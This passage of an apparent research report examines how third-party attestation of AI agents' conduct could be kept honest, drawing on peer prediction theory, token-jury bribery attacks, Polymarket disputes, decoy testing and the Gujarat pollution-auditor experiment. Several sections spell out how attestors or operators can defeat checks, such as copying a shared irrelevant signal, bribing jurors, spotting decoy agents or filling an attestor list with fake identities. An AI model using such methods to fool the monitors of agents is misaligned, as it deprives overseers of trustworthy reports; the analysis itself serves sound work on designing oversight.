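Luck would also outweigh the margin for a long time. With 5% of agents bad, an honest attestor would average about 6 points over 100 scored agents, with a standard deviation of nearly 6. Roughly one in six honest attestors would finish at zero or below. Miller and colleagues worry that raters who lose money this way will conclude that honesty doesn't pay.

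With more than two possible reports, the method of Dasgupta and Ghosh can reward dishonesty. If attestors grade agents from one to five, an agent that gets a 1 from one attestor is likely to get a 1 or a 2 from another, so both attestors can gain by reporting every 2 as a 1. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) solves this by counting two reports as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance would predict. The paper proves that no strategy then earns more than honesty, and that ignoring the evidence always earns less. In the 325,523 grades it examines, which students on online courses had given each other, the requirements of Dasgupta and Ghosh's method held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

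These proofs assume that a rater cares only about the payment from the scheme, and a bribe breaks that assumption. Miller and colleagues suggest raising the payments until they outweigh any outside interest. In our example, reporting a false pass instead of an honest flag costs an attestor about seven times its average pay per agent. To outweigh a $5,000 bribe, the fund would have to pay each attestor an average of about $700 for every agent it tested, even if nobody had offered it a bribe.

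### Copying a signal that has nothing to do with conduct

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but attestors can still earn points by varying their answers together. Suppose two attestors run no tests and both flag every agent whose identification number ends in 00 to 13. They flag 14% of agents, as honest attestors would, so the totals look normal. Their reports on the same agent always match, and their reports on different agents match 76% of the time, so each earns 0.24 points, four times what honest attestors earn.

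Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every scheme that relies only on raters' reports and doesn't know in advance how accurate reports should be distributed. Such a scheme can't distinguish the signal it is meant to collect from any other signal that raters share. If honest testing costs money and a shared signal is free, there will always be cases where everyone earns more by reporting the shared signal. Shnayder and colleagues accept the criticism and call the problem seemingly pervasive. Their scheme resists such copying only if honest reports vary and agree more than reports based on any other signal could. When misbehavior is rare, nearly all honest reports are passes, so that condition will usually fail.

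Attestors could drift into this without planning it. They would agree more often if they all ran the same easy public scan and reported its result than if each tested carefully and independently.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the studies that found truthful reporting offered many possible answers, which made coordination harder. Attestors who choose only between "pass" and "flag" can coordinate easily.

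Gao and colleagues propose checking some reports against a trusted evaluator and paying a flat amount for the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful, but Gao and colleagues prove that checks alone need less access to the truth than checks combined with any of the peer prediction schemes they examined. Suppose a point is worth $1,000, a test costs $10 and a trusted inspector is always right. If the fund scores reports against the inspector's findings and subtracts chance agreement as before, an honest attestor earns 0.076 points, or $76, per checked report, and one who copies earns nothing. Checking 13% of reports is then enough to pay for honest testing, whatever the other attestors do. If the fund also used peer prediction to score the unchecked reports, attestors who copied would earn $240 on each of them. The fund would have to check 74% of reports before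 the attestors as a group did better by being honest than by copying.

The low figure depends on generous rewards. Gao and colleagues assume rewards are free because they are thinking of grades and badges. If a point were worth only $150, the fund would have to check 88% of reports. Still, they say a scheme of this kind worked well over three years in a large class where students graded one another. Back-checks served a similar purpose in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

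### Deposits and disputes

Relying parties can accept each attestation unless somebody objects, instead of scoring every report. The attestor puts down a deposit when it publishes a claim. Anyone who disagrees puts down a deposit too, which triggers a ruling, and the winner takes the loser's deposit. If each deposit is $1,000 and gathering evidence costs $200, a challenge is profitable on average only for someone with more than a 60% chance of winning. That threshold discourages frivolous disputes, but it also protects a false attestation when the evidence is uncertain.

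Deposits are most useful for new attestors, which have little future business to lose. But the reputation inequality applies to deposits too. If one false pass in ten leads to a lost dispute, a deposit must be $50,000 to deter a $5,000 bribe on its own, which is more than many small attestors could afford.

Somebody also has to make the ruling. *ERC-8240* (Badoux, 2026), a draft standard for blockchain records about agents and assets, includes a function that lets anyone contest an attestation by filing a fingerprint of their counter-evidence. It recommends a panel of at least three certified evaluators and a 48-hour limit, but leaves the hardest part of the design, deciding who picks the evaluators and who scores them, to each implementation.

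*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of auditors for AI reasoning in which software, AI models and human experts vote. Each vote is weighted by the money the auditor has staked, some of which the auditor can lose. The paper proves that the network reaches correct decisions even if 30% of participation is adversarial. This helps protect against a fixed group of bad actors, but an attacker with enough money may be able to recruit from the other 70%.

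### The bribe that costs nothing

A jury of token holders usually works on the same principle as paying attestors to agree. Each juror votes on what happened, and those in the majority get a reward. If jurors expect one another to vote truthfully, each does best by voting truthfully too.

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, explains how to break such a jury, with an attack that he credits to Andrew Miller. Suppose jurors earn $10 for voting with the majority. An attacker makes a binding promise, perhaps through a program on a blockchain, to pay $11 to anyone who votes falsely, but only if the false side loses. A juror now faces these payoffs:

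| | You vote truthfully | You vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| The majority votes truthfully | $10 | $11 |
| The majority votes falsely | $0 | $10 |

Voting falsely pays more in both rows. If every juror votes for the higher payoff, the false side wins and the attacker owes nothing. The jurors don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the attacker has promised to pay them if it fails.

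The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise credible. With 1,001 jurors, that is at most $5,500, because the false side loses only if 500 or fewer jurors vote for it.

Buterin's preferred remedy, which he credits to Paul Sztorc, is to require large deposits from jurors and take more from the minority when the vote is closer. If jurors stood to lose $1,000 in a close vote, the attacker would have to promise each one more than $1,010 and be able to cover about $505,000. The attack would still cost nothing if it succeeded, but fewer people could attempt it. Buterin also considers letting a later jury decide which jurors deserve a reward. That fails if the attacker can corrupt some future round, because each earlier jury will then expect the next one to side with the attacker. His follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), describes this as a general weakness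 of such systems, which can resist attackers up to a certain size but let a large enough attacker succeed at no cost.

All this assumes that jurors care only about money. Buterin notes that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions has survived despite a similar theoretical flaw, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic. Jurors who own tokens may also worry that a corrupt verdict will reduce the tokens' value.

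That worry is weakest when ownership is widely spread. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, shows this for cryptocurrency miners. A small miner's choice barely affects whether an attack succeeds, and other people bear most of the damage. The same applies to jurors. If a juror owns $1,000 of tokens that would lose 10% of their value after a corrupt verdict, and has a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote, voting falsely costs the juror $1 on average in lost token value. A juror who owned most of the tokens would have far more to lose, but could also decide any case alone.

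### Token juries in practice

The best-documented token jury is UMA, a separate system whose token holders vote on disputed results for Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events. According to Fortune (2024), someone proposes a result, anyone can challenge it within two hours by posting a bond, and the token holders can decide the result if the dispute continues.

In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by Donald Trump. There was no agreement, but the market resolved to "yes". Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that when someone challenged the result, a large UMA holder cast many "yes" votes to sway the outcome. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

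A larger dispute that summer was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. The BBC and the New York Post called his outfit a suit, but the market was heading for "no", according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. The Defiant (2026) puts the market's size at $237 million. Everybody could see what Zelenskyy wore, so the dispute was about the meaning of "suit". The disagreement over whether robots.txt applies to ChatGPT-User is the same kind of dispute.

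In 2026, Wall Street Journal reporters used public blockchain records to check who was voting. They found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets, according to The Defiant. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that the Journal also found that the people ruling on contested bets were often the people who had placed them. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that about one dispute in five involved a voter with a financial stake.

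Barron's (2026) found conflicts more often. It randomly sampled 50 predictions that UMA votes had resolved over four months, and in 36 of them at least one voter had an active bet on the result. In every case the vote matched the bet. The two investigations covered different sets of markets, which may explain the difference.

These figures show that UMA's voters often aren't the "impartial arbiter" that Polymarket's website calls them. They don't show how often conflicted votes changed a result, and votes that match bets don't prove corruption, since somebody who sincerely expects "no" will probably bet on "no" and vote for it. An operator could likewise buy tokens and vote in a dispute about its own agent, and anonymous wallets would make it hard to exclude anyone with a stake.

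A near-unanimous vote offers little reassurance when jurors gain by joining the majority, because it may only show that they all guessed correctly which side would win. In June 2026, 98.6% of the voting power backed "no" on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31 (The Block, *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026), but traders were still furious.

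### Planting known violations

Rahman (2012), *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that doesn't depend on agreement. In the example that opens the 2010 working paper, Ann owns a restaurant, and Bob is supposed to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for mismatches, Bob can invent them. If she pays a bonus for clean counts, he can invent those, and if she pays a flat wage, he needn't count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the till to know which answer will get him paid.

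A fund could test attestors by running decoy agents and secretly making some of them misbehave. Suppose 5% of the decoys commit violations. Under Rahman's formula, the fund pays for correct answers in inverse proportion to how common each answer is: about $105 for passing a clean decoy and $2,000 for catching a bad one. An attestor that always says "pass" earns $105 on 95% of decoys, which averages $100. One that always flags also averages $100, as does one that copies identification numbers. An attestor that runs tests and is right 90% of the time averages $180, so testing pays if it costs less than $80.

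The fund would test the attestor with purpose-built agents, much as Cloudflare used purpose-built websites to test Perplexity's crawler. Because the fund already knows how these agents behave, it needs no second attestor or trusted inspector to check the attestor's reports. It can also plant as many violations as it likes, so the test works even when real misbehavior is rare.

Similar tests are common. Rahman mentions airport supervisors who superimpose images of bombs on X-ray screens, and investigators from a US government watchdog who smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test patrols. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into the tasks.

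The method works only if attestors can't recognize the decoys. A decoy with no customers and a week-old domain would be easy to spot, and an attestor could test it carefully while neglecting everyone else. Rahman also concedes that the contract is vulnerable to collusion. If the fund asked real operators to misbehave on cue, an operator could sell the secret to the attestor. The fund could avoid that risk by running the decoys itself, but its staff could still leak the list.

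Bribery requires a different test, because an attestor that takes bribes may still do excellent work on decoys that don't offer any. Rahman notes that police forces have set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would ask for protection money. A fund could similarly create decoy operators that try to bribe attestors into passing them.

Somebody would then have to watch the fund, and adding more layers of monitors doesn't necessarily help. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that when each guardian in a chain watches another, none has ethical motives, and neighbors can strike corrupt deals, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. A market of attestors that relied on money alone would face the same difficulty, so it needs at least one participant with other reasons to be honest, or a check from outside the chain.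 Websites that suffer from misbehaving agents could provide that check.

### Why counting attestors misleads

A relying party may reasonably trust an agent more after five passes than after one, but how much more depends on whether the attestors make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the five attestors misses 10% of bad agents and the relying party follows the majority. A bad agent then gets through if at least three of them miss it.

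| How the five attestors work | Bad agents that the majority misses |
|---|---|
| All test independently | 0.9% |
| Two share one result, three test independently | 2.8% |
| Three share one result, two test independently | 10% |
| All copy one attestor | 10% |

Once three of the five attestors share a result, they are the majority, and the two honest testers cannot change the outcome. The relying party sees five signatures even if only one party tested the agent.

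Attestors can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. If 5% of bad agents fool every attestor, as in the shopping example, a majority vote of five attestors misses 5.1% of bad agents, and a majority vote of a hundred still misses 5%. Attestors that use AI models as judges may well share blind spots like this. Huang and colleagues list several biases in AI judges, including a preference for longer answers and for the output of models from their own family. Five attestors that used the same model could all be lenient toward the same agents.

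Payment schemes can make this worse. Attestors have a reason to copy one another when they are rewarded for agreeing or when a jury punishes the minority. Even without such payments, copying takes less work than testing, and malware scanners have been found copying one another's verdicts.

Planted violations can reveal whether attestors make the same mistakes. If two attestors each miss 10% of violations independently, they should both miss about one planted violation in a hundred. If they both miss the same ten in a hundred, a relying party should count them as one attestor.

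## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

In theory, random assignment, payment from a common fund and back-checks all help attestors stay honest. In 2009 and 2010, researchers tried all three together on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

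### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, judging by their prices. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants that disclosed a payment had paid about $480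 on average.

A reputation for leniency could also help an auditor attract clients. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

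- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

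Rahman's contract, described earlier, requires somebody to plant violations. Duflo and colleagues regard back-checks as a good substitute here, because pollution varies enough on its own that an auditor can't guess the right answer.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants still under the old rules. The auditors there didn't know this could happen, so the comparison shows how they behaved when they expected no check.

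### False readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of that limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did.

If the cluster just below the limit had arisen because plants cleaned up only as much as the law requires, the back-checks would have found it too. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because inventing a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one.

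Across all pollutants, the new rules removed most of the false reports:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The difference fell by 81%. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, they passed about 65% of violations under the old rules and 14% under the new ones. Some false reporting clearly remained, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants just below the limit for particulate matter, while the back-checks put 14% there.

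Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at plants they had been assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so the new rules didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, gives this reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

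The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit were unlikely to be punished severely even if an auditor reported them honestly, so they had little reason to clean up.

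Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could keep inventing numbers if there were no back-checks. Without random assignment, the auditor's wish to be rehired would work against the back-checks. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover their cost.

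Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, though anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have had the same effect. When an audit firm had recently undergone a back-check at a plant under the old rules, its reports on other such plants also became more accurate, presumably because the firm had learned that it could be checked there too.

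Higher pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Auditors received about $420 more per audit under the new rules, but doing the measurements properly cost an estimated $520 more than not doing them. An average firm would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent its readings.

For AI agents, the most useful experiment that has not yet been run would test back-checks alone. Any relying party with the skill to repeat a test can do back-checks, whereas random assignment requires operators to accept an attestor they didn't choose.

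### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat kept some of the changes. The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but they also needed the agreement of the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, and that took until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that random assignment was still in use for the 2020–21 audits.

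The regulator didn't continue the on-site back-checks after the experiment. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the organization that helped fund the experiment, found that officials were still reading the audit reports instead of sending someone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspects that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, held up the back-checks.

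India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits government bodies, later examined auditors' reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. According to *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, some of the auditors' figures didn't match the regulator's inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they don't prove that false passes had returned. The units also included refineries and power stations, while the experiment covered small and medium plants. Regular back-checks would have shown whether the auditors were wrong.

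The regulator had few people to spare for them. CAG reports that the state cut the regulator's posts from 728 to 505 in 2018. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of permits the regulator oversaw under the main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analyzed each year rose by only a quarter.

Other states have been slow to adopt similar changes. An order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) exempted some plants from routine inspections if they submitted an audit by an auditor the board would choose at random and pay. 3ie found two years later that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also considered such a change, had put one into practice. The field evidence for the full package therefore comes from a single two-year trial.

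India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment in national rules, but left fees to later guidelines. The rules require a central agency to monitor auditors' performance, but the monitoring clause doesn't mention repeat measurements. The rules also list audits assigned by the plant itself among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Experts quoted in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) said the scheme's integrity would depend on the auditors' independence. In March 2026, the government chose the National Productivity Council to run the scheme, and in late May the council was still telling auditors that application forms would be available soon.

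In a newer trial in Surat, all 344 factories considered already had devices that sent live pollution readings to the regulator. Half of them, chosen at random, joined a market in which plants trade permits to pollute. According to J-PAL, they cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. Both groups had monitors, so the improvement came from attaching a price to the readings.

### Laboratory experiments

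In a laboratory, researchers can change who selects the auditor while everything else stays the same. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor. They could directly observe when an auditor compromised its independence, which is rarely possible in real audits. Auditors compromised their independence less often when investors had the power to hire and fire them.

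This supports letting relying parties choose attestors, even if operators pay. Stahl and Strausz's argument for seller payment is about who buys the information. A website could require an attestation from an attestor on its approved list and still have the operator pay for it.

A regulator could also choose the auditor. In *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?*, an experiment with 81 Chinese auditors, independence improved when a regulator designated the auditor. The auditors answered a survey, so the result is weaker evidence about what auditors would do with a real client and real money at stake.

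Making companies change auditors regularly seems less promising. *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* compared rotating the whole audit firm with rotating only the partner in charge. Non-professional investors did not see a significant difference in independence, though they trusted auditors more when the company had a strong audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) warns that rotation and compulsory tendering may not work if managers still strongly influence the appointment. These experiments mostly concern what investors believe, which can differ from how auditors behave. But Gujarat's old rules limited a firm to three years in a row at a plant, and auditors there still passed most violations.

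Operators also might not keep paying extra for an independent attestor. In a laboratory market run by Marshall (2015), sellers at first drastically overvalued an independent or expert auditor, then lowered their valuations as they saw the results. Buyers, from the start, valued the auditor at close to what its certification was worth.

### What carries over to AI agents

The Gujarat back-checks worked because a college could measure the same smokestack again. Emissions might change in ten days, but random changes average out over many readings, while a lenient auditor's errors consistently understate emissions. Cloudflare's test of Perplexity's crawler was repeatable in much the same way, but an operator can replace an agent's software overnight. A back-check of an agent would need to happen at almost the same time as the original test or identify the exact version tested.

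An agent's behavior also varies from one task to the next. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of its tasks, and two honest attestors each watch a different 50 tasks. Each has a 64% chance of seeing at least one violation, so the two will disagree about whether the agent breaks the rule 46% of the time. One failed back-check would therefore be weak evidence that the attestor was dishonest. A fund would have to compare results across many agents, as the researchers did across many plants.

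When conduct can't be repeated, as with private advice, a second attestor can only reread the transcript and can't tell from it whether anything is missing. Pollution auditors also had a numerical limit to report against, whereas people still dispute which agents robots.txt applies to.

The bigger difference is that Gujarat had a regulator that could make a plant accept an assigned auditor. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. An open market of attestors has no such regulator, though a gatekeeper like Cloudflare can impose a similar penalty by blocking an agent. To reproduce the Gujarat system, a gatekeeper would have to admit only agents that accepted a randomly assigned attestor, or operators would have to agree to let a clearinghouse assign attestors, as some proposals for AI auditing recommend.

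Although the law required the audits, about 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. Operators of AI agents with something to hide could avoid a voluntary scheme even more easily, unless gatekeepers counted a missing attestation against them.

Random assignment also needs a list of genuine attestors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified by the regulator. If an operator uses fake (Sybil) identities to control 30 of the 100 names on an open list, it will draw its own attestor 30% of the time. Somebody therefore has to control who joins the list, which makes the market less open.

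An agent market has two advantages over Gujarat's audit system. A website can check a published attestation against its own traffic logs, whereas people living near a Gujarat plant couldn't compare its audit report with what they saw because the reports were not public. Repeating a test can also be much cheaper. Testing a smokestack requires a laboratory and a visit from trained staff, but testing whether an agent obeys robots.txt requires little more than a new domain and a few questions, so relying parties could afford to back-check far more than 20% of the attestations about conduct they can observe.

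## Statistical studies of competition among auditors, inspectors and raters

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors, but not how many audit firms competed. Most evidence on competition comes from markets where some inspectors face more rivals than others. Nobody assigned those rivals at random, so each study has to show that something else, such as better cars or safer borrowers, didn't cause the differences in their results.

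### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. At the time of the study, the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing their cars. Most also did repairs, which were worth far more than the test. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year.

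*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The researchers counted how many other garages were within 0.2 miles of each garage (1.6 on average) and compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighborhood.

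Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with one more rival, about one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth rival.

The main alternative explanations are that garages cluster where cars are in better condition, or that mechanics learn tricks from their neighbors. To test these, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 closed facilities, where organizations such as police departments and utilities test their own vehicles. These facilities have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby.

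Differences in pass rates between older and newer cars provide further evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but some of its self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The test allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, so their pass rate has more room to rise for any reason, but better maintenance alone probably would not produce such a sharp contrast.

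New garages responded most strongly to competition. With no rival nearby, their pass rate was about one percentage point lower than that of established garages. But each extra rival raised it by 0.29 points, four times the effect on established garages. About 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year, so many of them had little future business to protect.

Strausz argues that high fees keep certifiers honest. Bennett and colleagues compared garages on either side of the boundary between the two price zones and found no clear difference in how they responded to competition. The comparison is imprecise, but an extra $16 per test would matter little to a garage that hoped to earn thousands from repairs. Minimum fees for attestors could fail to keep them honest for the same reason if they also sold consulting to operators.

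Competition explains only part of the leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Those estimates mostly concern an older test that was easier to cheat on, but they are much larger than the effect of one more rival. Drivers can also travel further than 0.2 miles to another garage. Reducing the number of attestors would probably do little good if operators could still choose among those that remained.

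### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the US market until a third, Fitch, grew through mergers and acquisitions from 1997. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. For example, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport.

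Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences in Fitch's market share to study how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better than it would otherwise have had. Comparing each firm with itself over time and adjusting for its finances reduced the estimate to one firm in nine, which was only marginally significant.

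Ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, firms with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with high ("investment-grade") ratings. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely to default. Ratings in those industries also explained less of the variation in bond yields, which reflect investors' own view of the risk.

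Attestation shopping can't easily explain this. Moody's and S&P rate almost all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so a company can't suppress a bad rating. This is close to the mandatory publication that Bolton and colleagues considered as a remedy, but the older agencies still seem to have become more generous. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting.

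Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth in an industry and that industry's profits or borrowing, which suggests that Fitch did not grow simply where borrowers were becoming safer. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large market share, so defaults there were apparently no harder to predict. They also repeated the analysis with market shares projected from 1995 data, which later events could not have influenced.

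*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015), however, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for industry effects that researchers can't observe directly. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for fixed differences between industries, so the dispute is probably about conditions that changed within an industry as Fitch grew. The evidence that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence from New York's garages.

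*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments' debt from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS did. DBRS, a smaller agency, appeared lenient, so some attestors may respond to a lenient rival by being strict to distinguish themselves, rather than by copying it.

The way a relying party combines ratings can also affect whether issuers seek more of them. Until July 2005, a leading bond index used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings, so one bad grade could classify a bond as junk. It then switched to the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings, so an issuer with one good and one bad rating had reason to seek a rating from Fitch. A gatekeeper that switched from requiring every attestor's approval to following the majority would similarly give operators reason to seek another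 attestor when the first two disagreed.

### Websites that sought a privacy seal

Businesses that seek voluntary certification may be worse than those that don't. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this with two seals that websites could buy to reassure visitors. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. BBBOnLine required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and to join a local Better Business Bureau, which added its own checks.

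Edelman measured how sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a different email address to see which forms led to spam, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. The comparison covered about half a million popular sites as of January 2006.

| Group | Sites | Share SiteAdvisor found untrustworthy |
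|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was evidence against a site, because 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones.

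Sites with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple sites can, and they may also be more likely to buy a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only these more complex sites, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. BBBOnLine's advantage is less certain because only three of its sites failed, the difference was not statistically significant, and the estimated advantage became negative among the more complex sites.

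Sites with something to hide had more to gain from a cheap badge, so the study doesn't show that the seal made any site behave worse. SiteAdvisor also tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules didn't necessarily forbid, and Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first.

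TRUSTe's enforcement record supports Edelman, however. By TRUSTe's own account, none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014), and the final order included a $200,000 payment (FTC, 2015).

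Edelman suggests that people kept trusting the seal because they learned slowly. TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation they had built. SiteAdvisor's later tests found none of the 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006.

BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, didn't win the market either. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications when it stopped accepting new ones. Its maximum fee was slightly lower than TRUSTe's, so price probably wasn't the obstacle. A strict attestor for AI agents could face the same problem unless gatekeepers gave its attestations more weight than a lenient competitor's.

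### Conflicting results on audit firms

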